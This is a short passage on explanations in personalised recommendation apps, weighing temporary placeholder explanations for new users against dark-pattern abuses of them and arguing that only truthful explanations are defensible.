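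The third possibility is the temporary placeholder that Malin Eiband, Daniel Buschek and colleagues proposed for new users of a personalised system. The paper about dark patterns, which Eiband and Buschek also worked on, shows how a company could abuse the idea. In one example, an online shop claims it does not yet have enough data to explain a recommendation, and reveals the factors only after the customer has placed an order. A placeholder is therefore defensible only if the company really lacks the information and replaces the text once it has a real explanation.

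An explanation can be informative even when the app doesn't know the user's tastes. The diet app could have told a new user, "We don't know your tastes yet, so these are our most popular meals." If true, this short message explains what the recommendation is based on. The main advantage of writing "since it was calculated by the algorithm" instead would be any extra trust it earned from users.
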